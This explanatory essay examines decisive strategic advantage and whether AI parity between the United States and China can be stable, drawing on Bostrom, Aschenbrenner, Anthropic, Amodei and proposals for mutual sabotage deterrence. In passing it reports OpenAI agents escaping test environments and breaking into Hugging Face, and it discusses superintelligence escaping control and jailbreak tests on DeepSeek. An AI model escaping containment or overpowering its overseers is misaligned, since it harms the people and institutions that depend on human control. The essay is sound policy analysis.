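# Decisive strategic advantage and whether AI parity between rival states can be stable

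## What a decisive advantage and a stable parity would be

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all its rivals. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to a possible outcome of competition between states, where one government gets so far ahead in AI that no other can resist it. AI parity means that rival states have roughly equal AI capability, or a gap too small for either to exploit. In practice, the rivals are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and build advanced AI. The United States is some months ahead in AI.

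The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) took to match the earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results in a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The lag looks longer than Raschka's figure in hacking and other cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for the best open-weight model, which is also Chinese. The gap in test scores is small. Caixin Global's *US and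 China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) put it at 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. The gap may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chip exports.

Suppose one of two nuclear-armed states is three months ahead of the other in AI. The government that is behind wants to know whether that lead could ever be used as a weapon against it, and the one ahead wants to know whether it could safely give up its lead.

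### A lead, a large lead and a decisive one

The idea that a lead in AI might differ in kind from other technological leads goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In this passage, quoted on organism.earth, Good writes about humanity and its machines and does not mention rival states.

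In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the discussion to rivals by asking whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. As Katja Grace (2014) summarised it in *Superintelligence 7*, the argument depends on the size of the gap between projects. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work.

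A government can infer little about the danger it faces from a lag of days or months unless it also knows how fast AI capability is growing. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable.

Grace's post also includes an early objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. New technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can exploit them, so anyone who expects a DSA from AI has to explain why AI is unusual. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The objection is weaker for a superpower than for a company, because a state that already accounts for a large share of the world's output needs a far smaller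 jump. Christiano also allowed that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives a later, stricter definition of a DSA as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and "to sustain that position indefinitely", a formula taken from forthcoming work by Coates. A state that could defeat everyone for eighteen months and then lost its edge would have had a DSA under Bostrom's definition but not under this one. Whether the advantage would last matters to the follower, because a government that expects to catch up has less reason to do anything desperate in the meantime. It matters less if the leader uses those eighteen months to make its advantage permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the winner does this by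 forcibly shutting down every other AI programme.

Being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough for a decisive advantage on either definition. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger by every measure and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have repelled every attempt at contact. These examples are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because outsiders have little to gain on North Sentinel, as Mateusz concedes, and installing a friendly government takes more power than disarming a rival.

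Even disarmament is a very demanding goal against a nuclear-armed rival, though. Patell and Guest note that the leader would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Mateusz describes leads that are large without being decisive: one that strengthens the leader's position in negotiations, or one that would let it win a war but with sizable losses. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what the rival has at the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) divides AI capability into levels and accepts that very advanced AI might give a DSA over a country that still had today's systems, but doubts that it would do so over a country one level behind.

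### Two meanings of stable parity

People who ask whether parity is stable may want to know whether a small gap closes by itself. If a gap starts at g and changes by a fixed percentage r each year, then after t years it is g × (1 + r)^t. The table shows a 10% lead over ten years, first for r = −20% and then for r = +20%.

| Year | Lead that shrinks by 20% a year | Lead that grows by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
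| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 61.9% |

Whether a gap shrinks or grows by itself does not depend on the size of the initial lead. A 1% lead that grows by 20% a year reaches 6.2% after ten years and 100% after about 25, at which point the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If gaps widen by themselves, parity would last only between exactly equal countries, and no two countries are exactly equal. This example assumes a fixed growth rate, but in an intelligence explosion the rate would rise for a time and the gap would widen faster.

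But a government might instead care whether either side could gain by attacking first. If neither could, the two have strategic stability, even if their capabilities are unequal. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) showed how nuclear powers could reach it, using the example of missiles on submarines. One side's submarine missiles are of little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so each state can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond. The number a state needs depends on how much destruction it thinks will deter an attack, not on the size of its rival's arsenal.

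States can therefore remain secure even when parity, as the table defines it, fails. If the lead in AI grows to 62% but the follower can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike (a second-strike capability), the leader gains nothing by attacking. Conversely, two states with identical arsenals are in great danger if those arsenals are easy to destroy, because each does better by firing first. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles made them. Patell and Guest add that at some points in the Cold War the United States deliberately shaped its nuclear forces for strategic stability rather than the capacity to win.

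Jervis answered two objections to taking comfort in this. The first is that a visible surplus of missiles may persuade other countries that the trailing state has given up the contest, and may make the leading state bolder in a crisis. The second is that a state with a surplus could fire a few missiles at a time, wear down its opponent's forces and dare it to escalate. He replied that both dangers depend largely on what political leaders believe. A government that patiently insists that any nuclear war would get out of control makes its rival's surplus much less valuable.

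That reply works less well for AI. Adding missiles to one side's submarines doesn't make the other side's submarines easier to find, but better AI might. Jervis himself assumes that anti-submarine warfare is "not up to its task". An AI lead could grow for years without harm and then undo strategic stability, and neither government would know in advance how large a lead that would take.

### The security dilemma

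Two governments that want nothing from each other can still end up in an arms race, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is what Jervis meant by the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary warned the king that a superior German navy would allow the German army to conquer Britain.

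The severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis split into a question about money and a question about timing. The first question is whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset a dollar that the other side spends on attacking forces. If it costs less, each response can be smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the arms race settles down. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait to be attacked. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted. In 1914 Europe's leaders believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and Jervis judged that armies that had known this would have dug in at home.

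The other variable is whether states can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others, and others can recognize an aggressor by what it buys. Together, the two variables give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the edge | Defence has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and strike as aggressors do | The dilemma persists, but both sides can be fairly secure at once |
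| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; deployments give warning | Doubly stable |

It is hard to say whether AI favours attack or defence, but its offensive and defensive uses will probably be hard to tell apart, which is a bad sign for stability. A data centre that trains models for medical research looks much like one that trains models to break into networks. The skill that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair will also find flaws in a rival's.

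Nuclear deterrence restrains each side by leaving its cities exposed to retaliation. Jervis counted weapons that protect those cities as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. If AI made a reliable missile shield possible, the government that built it could sincerely call it a defence of its citizens, but its rival would have good reason to see it as preparation for a first strike.

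### Security as the only aim

That problem is especially awkward for a government that holds to the security-only standard, the view that a state may seek only as much power as its citizens' safety requires. The standard excludes some common reasons for wanting to lead in AI, such as the desire for American values to dominate the future, which Mateusz attributes to advocates of an American race for AI. A security-only government would accept second place permanently if second place were safe.

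The standard is meaningful only if "security" is defined narrowly. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who, in 1930, stretched the word to cover the world's respect for France and the country's economic interests. Under that definition, almost any gain in power counts as self-defence. A narrower definition is protection from attack, conquest and coercion, which a weaker state can sometimes have.

Circumstances might push even a government with such modest aims to seek supremacy, a lead so large that no rival can resist or threaten the leader. Jervis thought the security dilemma was at its worst when states could be safe only by expanding, because states content with what they had would then have to behave like aggressors. In 1799, the French government wanted to protect the Republic and its satellites from invasion, and it went to war because it believed that only an offensive could do this.

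By the same reasoning, if AI parity is unstable, a state may need supremacy to protect its citizens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, states that premise in strong terms in *The free world must prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essays. Aschenbrenner argues that a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

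American officials and scientists had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Neither prediction was tested, because the United States got it first.

The conditional justifies a bid for supremacy only if parity is unstable in both of the senses above. A government that cares only about security has no reason to seek dominance if the gap widens for decades without exposing the follower to attack, or if the gap always closes before it becomes large enough to be fatal. Beijing can reason this way as easily as Washington, and if either state achieved supremacy, the other would have no security.

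Whether the conditional holds depends on four questions of fact. Can AI speed up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one? Does a lead grow or fade as the technology spreads, and could economic feedback widen it until the follower can no longer restore the balance (a decisive economic advantage)? Could an AI leader disable a nuclear-armed rival, including its retaliatory weapons? And would fear of a leap cause war before any leap occurs, because the state falling behind prefers to fight while it still can?

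## The view that parity cannot last and safety requires supremacy

Some people expect AI to let one state pull away from all the others, and conclude that a state can keep its citizens safe only by being the one that does.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner gave the clearest statement of this view in 2024, as a forecast. Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese models were then no better than those of second-tier American labs, and that the automation of AI research was still to come.

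The argument starts with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. A company can run vast numbers of them, which accelerates AI progress. A leader only months ahead then reaches "substantially superhuman" systems while the follower's are still at roughly human level. The leader sets billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and they make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Its robot factories multiply, so it can also outproduce the follower.

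Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, and the ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the state that was behind, because better sensors would find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its missiles on the ground, and factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

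The Gulf War comparison works better for a lead of years than for a lead of months. If a century of progress takes ten years, as Aschenbrenner forecasts, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 to 30 years of military technology, which matches the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A three-month lead amounts to only two and a half years. The claim that months could be decisive therefore depends mainly on the possibility that superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before anyone has built a new weapon. Aschenbrenner is more tentative about this and calls it plausible.

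### The premises

*Against racing to AGI* opposes this view but reconstructs it carefully. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. The paper finds four assumptions behind the call to build AGI first, and these are the first four premises below. The fifth premise is a moral one that turns a national interest into a duty.

1. AGI, or some other AI of similar power, is feasible soon.
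2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to build it, or probably will.
5. A state owes its citizens protection from attack, conquest and coercion.

The conclusion is that the state should try to get there first. This does not quite follow, because two governments that accepted all five premises might do better to agree not to race. *Against racing to AGI* uses a prisoner's dilemma between two unnamed actors to show how supporters of racing see this choice. The version below substitutes the United States and China for those actors. The American payoff comes first, and the numbers only rank the outcomes.

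| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

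Someone who accepts this table has to explain why the two governments can't make a deal. Aschenbrenner argues that "breakout" is too easy. Either side could break an agreement and run through an intelligence explosion in months, before the other could respond, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. He thinks a treaty would be least stable around the arrival of superintelligence, when it would matter most.

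The other weak point is the value of 4 assigned to racing alone. A state that races alone also risks losing control of its AI or provoking a war. If those dangers bring the value of racing alone below the 3 for mutual restraint, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back, and the obstacle to mutual restraint is a lack of trust between the two governments. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the view largely because it rates those dangers much higher than supporters of racing do.

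People who accept most of the premises have different motives. Some want to dominate, some fear that close competition will lower standards of conduct, and some want a lead so that they can slow down without falling behind.

### Winning outright

Official American statements mostly belong with the first group. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies. A memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also set dominance as the aim.

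The language became stronger in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A few days later, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also told reporters that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks, a view on which a country becomes safe by winning first.

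American policy has been less single-minded. At the end of September the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump then turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents during President Xi's visit that month.

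It is often unclear what winning would mean. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country could win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China is already ahead on the second, since developers downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Owning those models would bring China influence and business, but it would not disarm anyone. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A DSA would be a finish line. Without one, the country in second place can still catch up, and losing is much less frightening, so the claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is true only if premise 2 is true.

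### Near-equality as a danger

Bill Drexel argued in 2025 that near-equality between the United States and China is dangerous in itself because it weakens norms. This worry applies even if neither country wins. A developer whose rival might overtake it next month loses more by waiting for a safety test than one with a two-year lead, and a government facing such a close rival has more reason to delay regulation.

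Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument about American and Chinese labs. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites tests in which American government testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which include tighter export controls.

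These figures show that Chinese labs took fewer precautions, but not that close competition was the reason. Evidence for that would be precautions weakening as the gap narrowed and recovering as it widened. A national lead also doesn't reduce competition within the leading country. In the summer of 2026, when the United States was ahead of China, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If China fell two years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other, and China might take more risks to catch up.

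### A lead to spend on caution

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI, both to keep authoritarian governments from doing so and to protect the national security of the United States and other democracies. A large lead would also give democracies time to set the rules for the technology, and Anthropic thinks it would make China more willing to discuss safety with the United States. The company estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres and stopped them from training on the outputs of American models. It objects to the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest that neither side conclusively wins.

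A rival might not distinguish this lead from a bid for dominance. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States has an "overwhelming" advantage and a lead of one to two years that is still growing. Chinese officials would have to plan for how the United States might use that advantage, whatever its original purpose.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He was alarmed partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

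The plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

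Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. In the same essay he rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

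Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. Amodei said that the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Critics thought 14 days was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, which at 14 days each would add up to a delay of 84 days.

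The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled the effects and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians with a wide spread.

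If a country can slow down only by as much as it leads, the size of its lead limits how much delay it can accept for safety. At the start of December, estimates of the American lead ranged from about three months to about seven. Seven months would cover the delay from the longer waiting period, but three months would cover only part of it, and neither comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but a country that used all of it for caution would arrive at parity just as AI became most powerful. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible lead would allow, and therefore that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

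The United States may be able to slow AI development for longer than its current lead suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is roughly the square root of 3.5 because doubling compute less than doubles the rate of discovery. At that pace, a lab that had given up a seven-month lead could regain it in about eight months.

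Amodei gives a similar answer to people who worry about China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as laws that restrict its access to chips. Parrack adds that keeping this lead requires security that American labs do not yet have, because the lead could disappear overnight if China can steal the models or the research secrets behind them.

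### From a better model to domination

All these arguments assume that being ahead in AI gives a country power over others. In the September essay, Amodei warned that if China led, projects associated with its Communist Party would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this claim "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. To turn a better model into a fleet of drones, a country has to find minerals, make parts, build factories, train engineers and organise military units. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. For Bauschard, what matters is a specific capability that is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, works at scale and lasts beyond the next model release.

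Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI may escape human control while expecting China's AI to be an obedient weapon. This charge is weaker, because Amodei warns that Chinese projects might either lose control of their AI or keep control and use it against democracies.

The best reply to the main objection is that hacking needs no minerals or factories. Anthropic describes its Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, as able to find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself. A government could deploy such a capability within weeks. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from.

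This makes it quite believable that a better model could lead to serious harm, but domination is a much larger step. The skill needed to find flaws also helps to repair them, and with Mythos Preview the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The advantage may also be brief, since the best open-weight models trail by only six to seven months in hacking. And to dominate a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would have to disable its retaliatory weapons, which is far harder than breaking into its power grid.

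Parrack's figures suggest another reply. As AI does more of the work, a country's compute becomes a labour force. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China 0.5. The United States would then have 17 times as much AI labour for its economy and armed forces, including for designing weapons and running factories. This would fill part of the gap that Bauschard points to, although people and machines would still have to build the factories.

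But the American lead in compute also gives the United States less reason to fear losing. If turning a model into power depends on compute, a China with one-ninth of the American total could not dominate the United States just by having a slightly better model for a few months. It would need a much better model or many more chips. At least while the difference in compute lasts, China has more reason to fear an American lead than the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

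### Which premises each position needs

A state that seeks dominance could drop premise 4, since an ambitious government might want to rule the others even if no one else were racing. A government that only wants to protect its citizens needs premise 4, because without a rival close to a DSA, dominance would not protect them from anything. It also needs the other four premises, and it has to show that no agreement would work.

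Drexel's argument does not depend on premise 2, because close competition could wear down safety standards even if no lead were ever decisive. It probably does not depend on premise 1 either, since companies already compete over today's models. But it does depend on some form of premise 3, because if it did not matter which country led, a large Chinese lead would solve the problem as well as an American one.

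The argument for keeping a lead to allow time for caution also does not need premise 2. If a Chinese lead would make cyberattacks much worse, the United States would have good reason to stay ahead, even if that lead could never produce world domination. The argument does need premise 4, because if no one else were racing, the United States could slow down without a lead.

Without premise 2, these two positions are easier to defend, but they support only staying far enough ahead to keep up standards or to use some of the lead for a delay. A government could do either without being able to disarm anyone, so the argument for supremacy needs premise 2.

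## The view that no state should be allowed to make the leap

Some people accept that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage and conclude that no state should try to get it. They expect an attempt to end in war or in AI that nobody controls, and they think rivals have good reason to stop each other.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) work out what follows from the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, care above all about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman don't argue for either assumption, but they think anyone who holds both should be afraid to race.

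A decisive military advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress with systems of their own. It also requires AI that can defeat a nuclear deterrent. If China believed an American project was about to produce such a system, it would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories first. A limited attack, perhaps without nuclear weapons, might look less dangerous to Beijing than permanent subjection.

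Katzke and Futerman consider three cases in which the United States could race without much risk of war, and find none of them comforting. China might not have recognised the significance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would have to hide its data centres, power use, suppliers and researchers. Or China might hold off from attacking because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the models, China keeps pace at American expense. Preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force.

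Even if the project survives all this, an AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall, but they argue that it is more likely if the racing view's assumptions are right. A leap has to be very fast to be decisive, so the methods that control one generation of AI might fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

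A superintelligence that stayed under control would still be dangerous at home. Whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, and could stage a coup much more easily. A race also calls for speed and secrecy, which leave voters and Congress little chance to set limits beforehand. This argument is less likely to restrain China's leaders, who have no liberal democracy to protect, although they might fear the people who ran a Chinese project.

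To win, a state has to survive all three dangers. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be about 51%. Losing the race might still be worse, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be equally bad for American survival. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead unless it could reduce that 20% to below 10%, for example through a verifiable agreement.

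Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible. They accept that a general AI treaty would probably fail, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors who saw enough to check compliance would learn military secrets. But they think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify, since a project would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on the result. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make projects harder to spot. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a civilian product from a step towards superintelligence, and this difficulty has grown since 2024, because the companies that use AI to build better AI also sell their models to the public.

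### Parity kept by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have less faith in agreements. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily detect it, rivals could attack it, and China would not wait for the United States to finish without acting.

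Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state that builds superintelligence either loses control of it, which endangers everyone, or keeps control, which endangers its rivals, so its rivals want to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so because sabotage is relatively easy. The options range from covert interference with training, to cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects such a response has little to gain from making the bid.

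Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position, although elsewhere they write only that states are approaching it. To keep it stable, they recommend that rivals make clear which steps would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what goes on inside them. MAIM depends on leaving data centres exposed to sabotage, much as nuclear deterrence depends on leaving cities exposed to retaliation.

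MAIM would preserve parity by holding back the leader without helping the follower. States would still compete in chip manufacturing, drones and the use of AI in their economies. The threat is meant to deter a bid to overturn the nuclear balance, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish this from weapons that would let a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure. A rival watching a data centre could hardly know which kind of weapon the AI inside would design.

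### A gap or a threshold

MAIM works only if the state that is behind sees the danger, acts on it and succeeds. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats these as three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
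| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. Delaney thinks that whether it would then last for years depends on verification.

The first premise depends on what China would fear. Delaney argues that no fixed threshold gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap, so China will probably keep its power if its AI stays nearly as good as American AI. Fear of domination then gives China no reason to sabotage an American project that it can follow closely, however advanced the project becomes.

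The danger from loss of control depends on how capable an AI is in absolute terms. A superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten China even if Chinese AI were only a week behind. A Chinese government that feared domination would therefore watch the size of the American lead, while one that feared loss of control would watch the absolute capability of both countries' AI. Fear of losing control could justify sabotage when the two countries were nearly level, but it would also give China a reason to stop its own project.

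To respond, China would have to see the leap coming. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because its intelligence services are capable and American laboratories probably can't keep them out. China may notice too late if AI improves too fast, and the United States may never get a decisive lead if AI improves too slowly. Delaney thinks a leap lasting months to years would probably give China enough time.

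A government with good intelligence about a laboratory still does not know how that laboratory's next model will change the military balance. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the current leading kind of AI, will lead to superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) describes a similar impression from November, that Chinese AI companies had begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. But some of their leaders talk openly about recursive self-improvement, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

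### Objections to MAIM

Delaney also collects objections to MAIM and possible answers, drawing partly on a reply to critics that Hendrycks wrote with Khoja. One objection is that there is no clear line to defend, because the United States could add computing power gradually and never give China an obvious moment to act. A possible answer is that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. China could also show its limits by starting with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

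Critics also doubt that China would attack civilian projects in a nuclear-armed country, because such an attack would be far outside current norms and the United States might retaliate fiercely. Delaney replies that strategic thinking can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about a DSA, a reason to expect Washington to compromise. But hawks might prevail, or Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

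A third objection is that the United States could continue training AI in hardened underground sites or spread the training over many places. For now, a few large sites hold most of the computing power, and moving it would take money and time, during which China would catch up.

These answers make it plausible that threats could slow the United States, but they are less convincing about a crisis. A government that suspects a rival of a secret leap in AI has to infer it from incomplete intelligence, whereas a NATO commander can see a drone cross a border. The rival, in turn, has to decide whether a failed training run was sabotage or an accident.

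*Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat of sabotage may not last. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that are easiest to attack, so sabotage is more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it. AI may also make projects much better at resisting hackers and saboteurs. That might leave missiles as the only threat, and a state could fire them at a data centre because of a false report about what was inside. MAIM also works only if every important government already believes in it.

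The paper nevertheless leaves open whether deterrence is worth pursuing, because a race also increases the risk of nuclear war and deterrence might buy time for safety research. A government that chose deterrence would have to accept some uncomfortable policies. One that Delaney lists is stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects and don't have to resort to physical attacks. People who want the United States to keep its lead recommend the opposite.

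### How the danger changes the game

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the racing view's prisoner's dilemma and revises the payoffs in three steps, shown below from one state's point of view. The last row gives the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Best reply to a rival that holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
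| Racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| Catastrophic risk added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| Doubt about a DSA added | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| Benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Hold back |

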